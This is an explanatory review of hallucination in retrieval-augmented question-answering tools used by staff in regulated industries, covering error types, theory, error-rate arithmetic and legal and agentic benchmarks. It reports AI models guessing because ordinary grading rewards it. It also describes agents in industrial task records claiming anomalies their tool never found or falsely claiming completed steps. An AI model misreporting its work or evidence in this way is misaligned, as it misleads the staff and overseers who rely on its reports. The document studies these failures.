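# Hallucination in AI question-answering tools used by staff in regulated industries

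## How these tools work and the ways an answer can be wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Banks, insurers, law firms, hospitals, drug companies and industrial plants use these models to answer questions using their rules, manuals and internal documents. A tool is called staff-facing if the organisation's employees type the questions, and customer-facing if customers or patients do.

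The best-known weakness of these systems is hallucination, in which the model states something that is false or that its sources do not support. Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that early language models often produced nonsense, so their errors were easy to spot. Modern models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so a reader cannot tell from the tone of a sentence whether the fee it gives is correct.

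Staff often use these tools to look things up. At Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, customer-service staff search 13,000 internal articles with a tool named Athena, often while a customer waits on the line. FF News' *Lloyds Banking Group Accelerates Digital Transformation with AI-Powered Athena* reports that 21,000 staff made 2.1 million searches in part of 2025, and that the average search took about 20 seconds, down from 59. These figures come from the bank and don't measure accuracy. Lawyers use research products such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which answer legal questions from the vendors' databases of cases and statutes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested both. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, a tool named Neutron Enterprise helps workers find information in millions of pages of technical reports and regulations, according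 to The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

In medicine, a typical question is whether a treatment recommendation still holds. Doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally, and guideline bodies have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) uses such reversals to test models in the laboratory and does not study a hospital's own tool.

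Users within a single company can have different jobs. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which 55 employees from support, operations, compliance and product management asked roughly 4,000 questions on topics such as troubleshooting and internal policy.

### From question to cited answer

In an invented example, a bank clerk is on the phone with a customer who wants to pay off a loan early. The clerk asks the tool, "What fee applies if a customer repays a fixed-rate loan early?" Under section 7 of the bank's lending manual, in force since March 2026, the fee is 1% of the amount repaid, with no fee if the loan has less than twelve months left. The 2023 edition, which is still in the document store, set the fee at 2%. A good answer gives the 1% fee and the exception, and cites the current manual.

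These tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a document collection for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard architecture for AI in finance. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the form common today. Before the clerk asks a question, the system extracts the text of the manual and splits it into short passages, or chunks. An embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together, and a database stores the vectors. When the question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, and the system fetches the chunks whose vectors are nearest. It adds them to the prompt with the question,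 and the language model writes an answer. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam, and answering without retrieval to a closed-book one.

In this basic form, the similarity search alone chooses the passages the language model receives, which may include both editions of the manual or only the old one. If the software splits the text after a fixed number of words, the 1% may end up in one chunk and the twelve-month exception in the next, and the search may fetch only the first. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for staff at Chinese public-service windows and hotlines that splits each document by article, so that no chunk combines two articles with different effective dates.

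A newer variant, agentic RAG, lets the model choose what to search for and which search tool to use. Such a system could find the fee and then search for exceptions to it. But the model decides whether to run that second search, so some of the risk moves from the search step to the model's choices.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) distinguishes systems that cite sources while generating an answer from systems that generate the answer first and look for sources afterwards. A tool of the second kind may write "1%" and only then search for a passage to cite. Citing during generation doesn't guarantee that the answer came from the cited source either. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model can produce an answer from its training and attach a citation that is merely plausible. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs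 and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that up to 57% of citations in RAG answers arose in this way. Such a citation may still lead to a passage that supports the answer, but if a bank's own fee differs from the fee that was common in the training text, the tool may give the common fee and cite a passage that doesn't support it.

### How the answer about the fee can go wrong

The most obvious error is a false statement, as when the tool has the right passage but answers "3%". Cho and colleagues had domain experts examine flagged errors from a deployed financial chatbot, and the experts confirmed 224 as hallucinations. Of these, 45 contradicted the documents or the earlier conversation, including 22 wrong numbers. More often, in 82 cases, the chatbot added something the documents did not support. In the clerk's case, that would mean giving the right fee but inventing a requirement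 of thirty days' notice.

A tool can also make a true statement but cite a source that does not support it. For example, it may give the clerk the 1% and the exception but link to the page on late-payment charges. Magesh and colleagues call such an answer misgrounded. Their example is the correct statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, cited to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. A clerk who opens the link will quickly find the mismatch, but one who doesn't will wrongly take the link as a sign of reliability.

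A tool can also invent a source, such as a "Lending Circular 14/2025" that the bank never issued. A tool that retrieves from a fixed collection and builds its links from that collection's index cannot link to a document that does not exist, but its text can still attribute an invented paragraph to a real document. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's product did this with the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. Vendors who promise citations free of hallucination may mean only that the linked documents exist.

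A tool can appear to work at every step and still answer from a superseded rule. It finds the 2023 manual, reports the 2% fee accurately and cites the page. Similarity search cannot prevent this, because the old and new passages use almost the same words. Sometimes the search even ranks the newer document as less relevant. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a case in which a note announcing a software fix ranked 420th among 2,300 documents for a question about the flaw it fixed, so the system answered that no fix existed.

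The model also can't be relied on to notice that a document is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one genuine but outdated document. Without any instruction to trust the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and a Qwen model in 37%. These are older open models, but a single outdated document also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from the newer GPT-5.5. In another test, the researchers changed only the date of the question, from a time when the rule in the old document applied to a time when it no longer did. This had little effect on the answers. When the prompt explicitly stated when the rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases. For the bank, this suggests that a line reading "not valid after February 2026" will help more than "January 2023"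 at the top of the old manual, and that removing the old edition from the search would be safer still.

An answer to a different question is harder to classify, since all of its facts may be right. For example, the clerk asks for the fee on fixed-rate loans and gets a correctly cited fee for variable-rate ones. Cho and colleagues sorted 224 hallucinations, and 21 were of this type. Wang and colleagues saw a similar error when they asked a commercial retrieval service for a prefecture's housing targets. The service cited 35 documents and returned county-level figures that did not match the city-wide targets in the source.

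An omitted condition is harder to notice. The manual supports the answer "The fee is 1% of the amount repaid", but a customer with eight months left on the loan owes no fee and would be charged one by mistake. Researchers differ in how they grade such answers. Magesh and colleagues label an answer correct if it contains correct information but does not fully address the question, so their error rate may not include omissions. Wang and colleagues list the points each answer should contain and award a share of the marks for those it covers.

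The two remaining errors concern abstention, the tool's reply that it cannot answer from its documents. Suppose the customer's loan came from another lender, which the bank later bought, and no document in the collection gives the fee for such loans. The tool should abstain. Answering "1%" anyway is false acceptance, which accounted for 65 of the 224 cases in the financial chatbot. In a legal example, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and the tool offered a real case that another judge had decided.

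False refusal is the reverse. The tool replies that it cannot find the fee even though section 7 of the manual is among the retrieved passages. The reply does not misstate the fee, so it falls outside the usual meaning of hallucination, although Cho and colleagues count it as one (11 of the 224). It wastes the clerk's time and may lead the clerk to guess. Models differ considerably in which error they make more often. In a laboratory test by the same team with 404 prompts per model, an automatic grader found 186 false refusals by GPT-4o and 3 by Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 14 false acceptances by GPT-4o and 44 by Gemini. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a model can make few errors of one kind and many of the other, which is why both counts are needed to judge a tool.

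### Correct and grounded are separate properties

An answer is correct if it is true of the world, the law or the procedure in force. It is grounded if it is supported by the passage it cites or the one the system supplied. An answer can have one of these properties without the other, as four possible answers to the clerk show.

| Correct? | Grounded? | Answer to the clerk | What the clerk finds in the cited passage |
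|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1%, no fee in the last twelve months; cites the 2026 manual | The same rule |
| Yes | No | 1%, no fee in the last twelve months; cites the page on late-payment charges | Nothing about early repayment |
| No | Yes | 2%; cites the 2023 manual | The same 2%, which no longer applies |
| No | No | 3%; cites the 2026 manual | A different fee |

Opening the link does not reveal that the fee is superseded, because the linked passage matches the wrong answer. The clerk can catch the error only if they know that a later edition exists. A correct answer without support is less harmful to the customer but is still a defect, and it can occur without a bad citation. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which may be true but is not in the source.

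Computer scientists usually call an answer "grounded" if it follows the documents provided, and the table uses the word in that sense. Some legal work uses a stricter meaning, which causes confusion when people compare figures. Magesh and colleagues require a valid reference to the law that governs the question, so a citation to a case from the wrong jurisdiction fails their test even if the case supports every word of the answer.

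### What regulation changes, and who is asking

In a regulated industry, a named person or firm is responsible when an answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues describe service-window staff who are "answerable for what they say", although they did not write the documents they cite. Citizens treat a figure from these staff as an official commitment, and undoing its consequences takes an administrative proceeding. Lawyers likewise remain responsible for what they file and have a duty to check it.

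The bank may also have to explain a decision later. If an auditor asks in two years why it charged a customer 2%, the bank will need to identify the document, version and provision that the answer relied on. A missing or misleading citation is therefore a problem even if the customer paid the right amount.

A staff-facing tool puts an employee between the answer and the person it affects. A bank clerk can check the manual, or may notice that a 3% fee looks odd. A customer using a chatbot usually has less to go on. But once the clerk repeats a wrong fee, it carries the bank's authority, so the customer has little reason to doubt it. An error rate from a customer-facing chatbot doesn't transfer directly to a staff tool, because the questions, the documents and the share of wrong answers caught in time may all differ.

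Many published figures, however, come from customer-facing or laboratory systems. The outdated-document experiments took place in a laboratory, and Cho and colleagues do not say that the users of their financial chatbot are employees. Wang and colleagues' tool does serve staff, but they measured its answer quality on 200 prepared questions rather than on questions staff had asked. The following sections therefore give the setting for each figure.

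## Theory: why models guess, and what retrieved documents can change

A language model that has never processed the bank's lending manual can still name an early-repayment fee. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace such answers to the two stages of a model's training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers adjust it to give useful and accurate answers. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. The same team published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

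### Errors that begin in pretraining

The argument starts from an easier task than answering questions. Suppose a test mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of false ones, picked at random from all the plausible false statements, and the task is to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. A statement counts as labelled "valid" if its probability is above a threshold, which the proof sets at 1 divided by the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

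error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when labelling − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The proof uses a weaker measure of calibration, in which δ is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the training text.

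As an example, suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 364 false dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model in effect labels them all invalid, including the true one. Since true statements make up half the test, the labelling error is 50%. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a generating error of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is very close to the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

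Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because training tends to raise or lower all the above-threshold probabilities by a common factor if doing so would fit the training text better. A model that wrote "I don't know" far more often than its training text does would avoid many errors, but it would predict the text badly. The proof assumes every statement in the training text is true, so cleaning the data cannot remove this source of error.

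Kalai and colleagues show that, for facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample turn up only once, many others probably did not turn up at all, so the number of facts seen once is an estimate of how much is missing from the training text. It doesn't mean that the model forgets the facts it saw once. The exact bound subtracts some corrections, which come to about two percentage points for a calibrated model and 100 million training examples, so the 20% becomes 18%.

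A bank's own fee is an extreme case, because the training text probably never included the bank's manual. But most such fees fall in a narrow range, so a model will guess a fee correctly more often than a birthday, and a wrong guess will look reasonable to the clerk.

Missing facts do not explain every error. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references to them. The *Nature* version suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Some models also fail at tasks when they have all the information they need. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Retrieved documents can supply a missing fee, but they may not help a model that misapplies the fee to the customer's balance.

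### Why ordinary grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing raises a model's expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks the team examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit.

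Two OpenAI models from 2025 show how this affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors. The grader chooses a confidence threshold t and states the rule in the prompt: a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

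p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9, so an answer held with 80% confidence scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average, and abstaining is better. Ordinary grading corresponds to t = 0. The same answer then scores 0.8, and the model should give it. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, although the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake. A bank that chose t = 0.9 would in effect be deciding that one wrong fee does as much harm as nine right ones do good.

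In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested how grading affects the choice of safeguards, using Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, this safeguard lowered all four models' scores (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42) because some abstentions replaced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the same safeguard raised all four scores, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

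The team also stated the penalty in the prompt. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Newer models may do better. Still, the scoring rule can only make abstention the better choice. To follow it, a model must estimate its own chance of being right with rough accuracy, and these models were overconfident.

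Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess either. If the search finds nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours answering over abstaining. The clerk is in this situation with the loan from the acquired lender, because no document gives a fee for it.

### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, try to prove that no language model can be free of hallucination. They treat a model as a computer program that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct answer to each question. Using a method called diagonalisation, they number all the models in some class and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's output, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's output, and so on. Every model in the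 class is therefore wrong at least once. A small change to the construction makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

The proof is sound, but it chooses the correct answers so that every model gets some of them wrong. The lending manual wasn't written that way. It answers a limited number of questions, and a program can store the right answer to any finite list. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with an imaginary system that has a database of answers and a calculator, and never hallucinates because it replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, *why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim of inevitability because models can abstain when uncertain.

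Xu and colleagues concede part of this. Their formal definition treats any output other than the single correct one as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would count as one, but in their discussion they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also write that their most general theorem does not apply to models that receive outside knowledge, such as from a database, as RAG tools do. They maintain that a model that answers even some questions beyond its training data will be wrong in some possible world. That is true, but a bank needs to know about the errors a tool makes in actual use.

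Another reply is that the proof is correct but has little practical importance, because an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of coming up. There are infinitely many questions more than a million characters long, for example, but staff will not type them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data and a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. They infer that when a real model fails, the cause lies in the data or the algorithm. Their proof assumes some prior knowledge of how long the questions will be, and that the set of acceptable answers stays fixed over time. But answers can change. For example, the bank changed its fee in March 2026, so even a model that had learned the old rules perfectly would get the fee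 wrong without the new manual.

Imamura (2026) shows, in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, that a program answering yes-or-no questions may have to abstain on some that have answers if it is to avoid all errors. The result concerns formal theories of arithmetic in which some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. Even if a program may abstain on the statements that are neither, it cannot answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one. This limit does not apply to simpler theories that have a complete decision procedure, or to a finite list of questions. Imamura notes that the theorem gives no estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

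A more practical objection to relying on abstention comes from *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), which attributes hallucination to a wrong internal picture of the world. A model with such a picture may be confident in a wrong answer, and a confidence threshold will not stop it. The superseded manual has a similar effect. A tool that finds only the 2023 edition is likely to be confident in the 2% fee, so raising t from 0.75 to 0.9 may not change its answer. The same paper argues that retrieval helps most when the truth lies in an outside source and consists mainly of separate facts. That description fits a fee lookup better than a question about how three provisions interact.

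The impossibility proofs are a good reason to distrust a vendor who guarantees that a staff-facing tool will correctly answer any possible question, but they don't set a minimum error rate for questions about loan fees.

### A formula for the share of wrong answers

Retrieval divides questions into those for which the tool has found what it needs and those for which it has not. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the retrieved passages sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite, plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. The 2023 manual alone is therefore sufficient context for the question about the fee, even though it leads to the wrong answer. If the search returns both editions and nothing indicates which one applies, the context is contradictory and so insufficient.

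Four quantities then determine how often the tool is wrong:

- s is the share of questions with sufficient context.
- e1 is the share of those questions that the tool answers wrongly.
- a is the share of the remaining questions that it answers anyway, which is the rate of false acceptance.
- e2 is the share of those unsupported answers that are wrong.

Out of all questions, a share s has sufficient context, and the tool gets a fraction e1 of them wrong. That contributes s·e1. The remaining share is 1 − s. The tool answers a fraction a of these, and a fraction e2 of the answers are wrong, which contributes (1 − s)·a·e2. The two kinds of question do not overlap, so the total is

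share of wrong answers = s·e1 + (1 − s)·a·e2

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) gives an example of an error that belongs in the second term. A user asks how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covers 2018 but does not mention fundraising, and the system answers that the company raised nothing when it should have abstained.

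If s = 0.9, e1 = 0.03, a = 0.5 and e2 = 0.6 (invented values), the search finds sufficient context for 900 of every 1,000 questions, and the tool answers 27 of those wrongly. It answers 50 of the other 100 and gets 30 wrong. The total is 57 wrong answers, or 5.7% of all questions. More than half of these errors come from the 10% of questions for which the search did not find sufficient context.

The bank could improve the search so that s rises to 0.95, which lowers the share of wrong answers to 4.35%. Or it could keep the same search and make the tool abstain more often, so that a falls to 0.1, which lowers the share to 3.3%. The table compares these changes, using the penalty of 9 from the scoring rule and assuming that the tool never abstains when the context is sufficient.

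| Per 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 893 | 57 | 50 | 380 |
| Better retrieval (s = 0.95) | 931.5 | 43.5 | 25 | 540 |
| More abstention (a = 0.1) | 877 | 33 | 90 | 580 |
| Both | 923.5 | 31.5 | 45 | 640 |

More abstention gives fewer right answers than the starting point, because some of the unsupported guesses were correct. Ordinary grading would rank it last. Better retrieval has the highest accuracy of the four versions but leaves more wrong answers than either version with more abstention. If the bank can make only one of the two changes, more abstention is the better choice, with these values, once a wrong answer does more than about 5.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

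The formula also shows that better retrieval prevents fewer errors once the tool has learned to abstain. Each question that moves from insufficient to sufficient context changes its chance of a wrong answer from a·e2 to e1. That chance falls from 30% to 3% at the starting point, but only from 6% to 3% after the tool has learned to abstain. Adding better retrieval at that stage therefore lowers the share of wrong answers only from 3.3% to 3.15%, and the main gain is 46.5 more right answers for the clerks. Even if the tool always abstains when context is insufficient (a = 0), the 27 errors on questions with sufficient context remain, including any that come from superseded manuals.

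In practice the four quantities are not independent. A tool that becomes more cautious will probably also refuse some questions it could have answered. If it refused 5% of those with sufficient context, it would give about 44 fewer right answers and about one fewer wrong one, and its score would fall from 580 to about 549. But a tool that drops its least certain guesses first will have a lower e2 among the rest. Better retrieval may also bring in harder questions, which would raise e1. Developers can lower a in several ways. Joren and colleagues used a separate small model to decide when the main model should answer, based on its confidence and on whether the context was sufficient. Developers can also train the main model itself to abstain, as the section on systems in daily use describes for a bank.

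### The values a workplace has to measure

The theory doesn't give values for s, e1, a or e2 at a particular bank or hospital. Joren and colleagues found that models from 2024 made errors even with sufficient context and were often right without it, so it isn't safe to set e1 to 0 or e2 to 1. The value of a can differ widely between products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) reports that three commercial products answered between 16.7% and 98.1% of the time when the documents lacked the answer, though the test had only 18 such questions. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires work for a company that sells one of the products. Varying a across that range, with the other invented values unchanged, would raise the share of wrong answers from 3.7% to 8.6%.

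To estimate a, the bank can ask the tool questions that its documents do not answer, which takes fairly little work. Estimating s takes more work because someone has to read the retrieved passages for a sample of real staff questions. Estimating e1 requires a checker who knows which rule is in force. The bank has to set the penalty for a wrong answer by weighing the harm of charging a customer the wrong fee against the time a clerk loses when the tool abstains.

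## How a rate of wrong answers is calculated

The same set of answers can have an error rate of 1.5% if one counts single statements, or 20.1% if one counts whole answers. Both figures come from a University of Luxembourg study of eight RAG systems, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026).

### Counting statements and counting answers

The test has 317 questions: 149 in English on the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combines one of two search methods with one of four models (GPT-5, GPT-4, Mixtral-8x7B or Llama 3.1 8B). The first search method, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while the second, an embedding model called E5, compares meanings. All four models are old by now, so the study is a better guide to how error rates behave than to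 what a current tool would score.

A companion paper by the same team, *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), explains how they made the test. GPT-4 wrote questions and reference answers from the two laws, and a legal expert reviewed them. For each question, a system retrieved ten passages and wrote one answer. Software then split the answer into claims, the smallest factual statements that a grader can check separately. For example, "The fee is 1%, with no fee in the last twelve months" contains two claims. A claim counted as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it.

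The claim-level rate is the share of claims that are hallucinated, and the answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, these rates were 1.5% and 20.1%. The answers were long, with 17.9 claims on average, so each one had many chances to go wrong. If every claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being hallucinated, the share of answers with at least one would be

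1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 24%

The measured 20.1% is lower, mainly because errors cluster in the same answers. Thirty of the 149 answers contained hallucinated claims: 15 had one, 11 had two, three had three and one had five, 51 in total. If those 51 had been spread at random across answers of equal length, about 43 answers would have contained at least one. Differences in length also lower the result a little. If half the answers had 6 claims and half had 30, the rate would be 22.6%, compared with 23.8% if all had 18.

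The gap is larger than it looks. The 1.5% is an average of each answer's share, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims gives 51 out of roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. At that rate, the formula predicts 29%.

A clerk who reads a whole answer to a customer needs the answer-level rate. In a small test, it is also the less certain of the two rates. The measured rate here is 20.1%, but with only 149 questions, the margin from chance alone runs from about 14% to 27%.

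### Long answers and unsupported statements

The table gives results for four of the eight systems on the GDPR questions. The last column is the strict answer-level rate, which counts only claims that contradict the evidence, not those that merely lack support.

| System | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Answer-level rate | Strict answer-level rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% |
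| E5 + GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |

The first two systems hallucinated in the same number of answers, but the first has half the claim-level rate of the second because its answers are 2.6 times as long. A vendor could exploit this by padding answers with true claims. If a tool gives the clerk two claims and one states the wrong fee, its claim-level rate is 50%. Adding eight true claims about the loan lowers the rate to 10%, but the customer still pays the wrong fee.

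Shorter answers tend to lower the answer-level rate, but they may leave out the twelve-month exception. Neither rate would show this omission, because it adds no hallucinated claim. The companion paper therefore also measures how much of the reference answer each system covered. BM25 with GPT-5 covered 78% on the GDPR.

Counting unsupported statements as hallucinations can reverse a ranking. E5 with GPT-5 has the second-highest answer-level rate of the eight systems but the lowest strict rate. Most of its hallucinated claims were additions that the evidence neither supported nor contradicted, like the invented thirty days' notice in the clerk's case. A bank has good reason to count these additions, since a customer who relies on an invented requirement may lose money.

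There is also reason to doubt the strict rates. Contradicted claims should be a subset of hallucinated ones, so the strict rate should never exceed the ordinary rate, but it does in five of the sixteen results. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the ordinary rate is 8.3%. Perhaps a retrieved passage supported some claims that contradicted the reference answer, but the study does not explain the discrepancy.

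The grading software, RefChecker, is also bad at recognising contradictions. The legal expert found 7 contradicted claims among 453 on the GDPR. RefChecker caught one of the 7 and flagged about 37 others by mistake, so its total was more than five times the expert's. On the civil code, it flagged 33 claims, 8 of them correctly, while the expert found 24. When real errors are this rare, false alarms can outnumber them even if the false-alarm rate is modest.

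The choice of evidence affects the rate even more. For BM25 with GPT-5 on the GDPR, the reference answers supported only 49.6% of the claims, and retrieved passages supported almost all the others. A grader who accepted only the reference answers as evidence would report a claim-level rate of about 50% instead of 1.5%. That would be too harsh, because reference answers are short and many of the additional claims are probably true. But accepting any retrieved passage as evidence is too lenient for a bank with old manuals in its document store. The 2% fee from the 2023 edition would pass because a retrieved passage supports it, even though it is no longer correct.

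### The mix of questions

Of the 317 questions, 268 ask for general legal research, 33 ask for a specific fact such as a date, and 3 concern a particular jurisdiction or time. Only 13 rest on a false premise, which the system should correct. One of these asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement.

On general research questions, BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 22.1% of GDPR answers and 10.2% of civil-code answers. On questions about specific facts, it hallucinated in 11.1% of GDPR answers (one answer in nine) and in none of the civil-code answers. It made no errors on the 13 false-premise questions, whereas BM25 with Mixtral hallucinated in all five of its false-premise answers on the civil code.

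The team then tested the six systems that didn't use Mixtral on 142 new questions written by an outside legal expert. Many more of these questions contained false premises. BM25 with GPT-5 hallucinated in 31% of its false-premise answers on the GDPR and 32% on the civil code. It had not hallucinated on any of the 13 false-premise questions in the original set. The chance of that would have been under 1% if its true rate on them were 31%, so the new questions were probably harder. GPT-4 wrote the original questions, and a model may more easily spot a false premise invented by a related model.

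The difference between false-premise and general research questions varied by subject. On the new GDPR questions, the same system hallucinated about twice as often on false-premise questions as on general research questions (31% against 16%), but on the civil code questions the two rates were almost equal (32% and 31%).

Das and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern holds on the new questions. Llama did mostly remain the weakest model. But on the civil code, the answer-level rate for BM25 with GPT-5, previously the best system, rose from 8.3% to 33.8%, while E5 with GPT-4 had the lowest rates on both laws (4.2% and 8.5%). A bank choosing between products could have picked a different one depending on who wrote the questions. Answer length again affected the rates. On the GDPR, answers from BM25 with GPT-5 shrank from 17.9 claims to 5.2. Its claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 7.2%,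 but its answer-level rate rose only from 20.1% to 22.5%.

The study also sorts the original questions by the role of the person who might ask them: a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert. No real users took part. With BM25 and Llama on the civil code, hallucinations appeared in 26% of answers to experts' questions, 72% for civil officers and 80% for citizens. With BM25 and GPT-5, the order reversed, with rates of 11.7% for experts, 3.5% for civil officers and 2.9% for citizens.

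This comparison is flawed because some of the difference between the models may come from the passages they were given to read. The companion paper reports that BM25 found about 65% of the needed information on the civil code in the Llama and Mixtral runs and about 91% in the GPT runs, although the same search method should find the same passages whichever model writes the answer. The results are a reason to test a staff tool with questions from each group of employees who will use it, but they don't show that citizens' questions are harder in general.

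### Errors before the final answer

Claims and answers are both units of the text the user reads, but an agentic tool takes several steps before it writes that text. In the clerk's case, it might search for exceptions to the fee, receive an error message, and report that there are none. A grader who reads only the answer cannot tell that the search failed.

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) examined 225 records of AI agents working on 42 simulated industrial tasks, such as finding faults in sensor data. Each record lists the agents' reasoning, the tools they called and what the tools returned. Human reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each record. They found at least one hallucination in 153 of the 224 records with complete labels, or 68.3%. The rate ranged from 52.4% to 81.0% across the six model configurations.

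In one task, the user asked whether the flow of cooling water in Chiller 6 had been abnormal during a certain week. The agents downloaded the data, confirmed that it included the right sensor and ran a tool to detect anomalies. The tool returned nothing, but the last agent answered, "Yes, anomalies were detected". If the flow had been abnormal that week, a grader comparing the answer with the correct one would have marked it as right, even though the agent had no evidence for it.

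The reviewers also marked where the errors occurred. Of 179 marked locations, 58 were in responses and 121 were in reasoning, tool calls or tool results. Procedural errors, such as skipping a required step or falsely claiming to have completed one, were the most common type, at 38.5% of the total.

Checking final answers would not necessarily miss two-thirds of the errors, because an early error may also show up in the answer, and Badave and colleagues did not grade the same records by final answer alone. The 68.3% also can't be compared directly with an answer-level rate, because the definition includes skipped steps and agents acting outside their role. Still, when the procedure was faulty, a right answer gives a plant little evidence that the next one will be right.

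### How a language model grades answers

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge receives a prompt containing the answer, instructions and usually some evidence. RefChecker's judge compares one claim with one text and decides whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a RAG assistant for policy questions, GPT-5.4 gave each answer two separate scores from 0 to 2, one for groundedness and one for correctness. Other judges read two answers and pick the better one.

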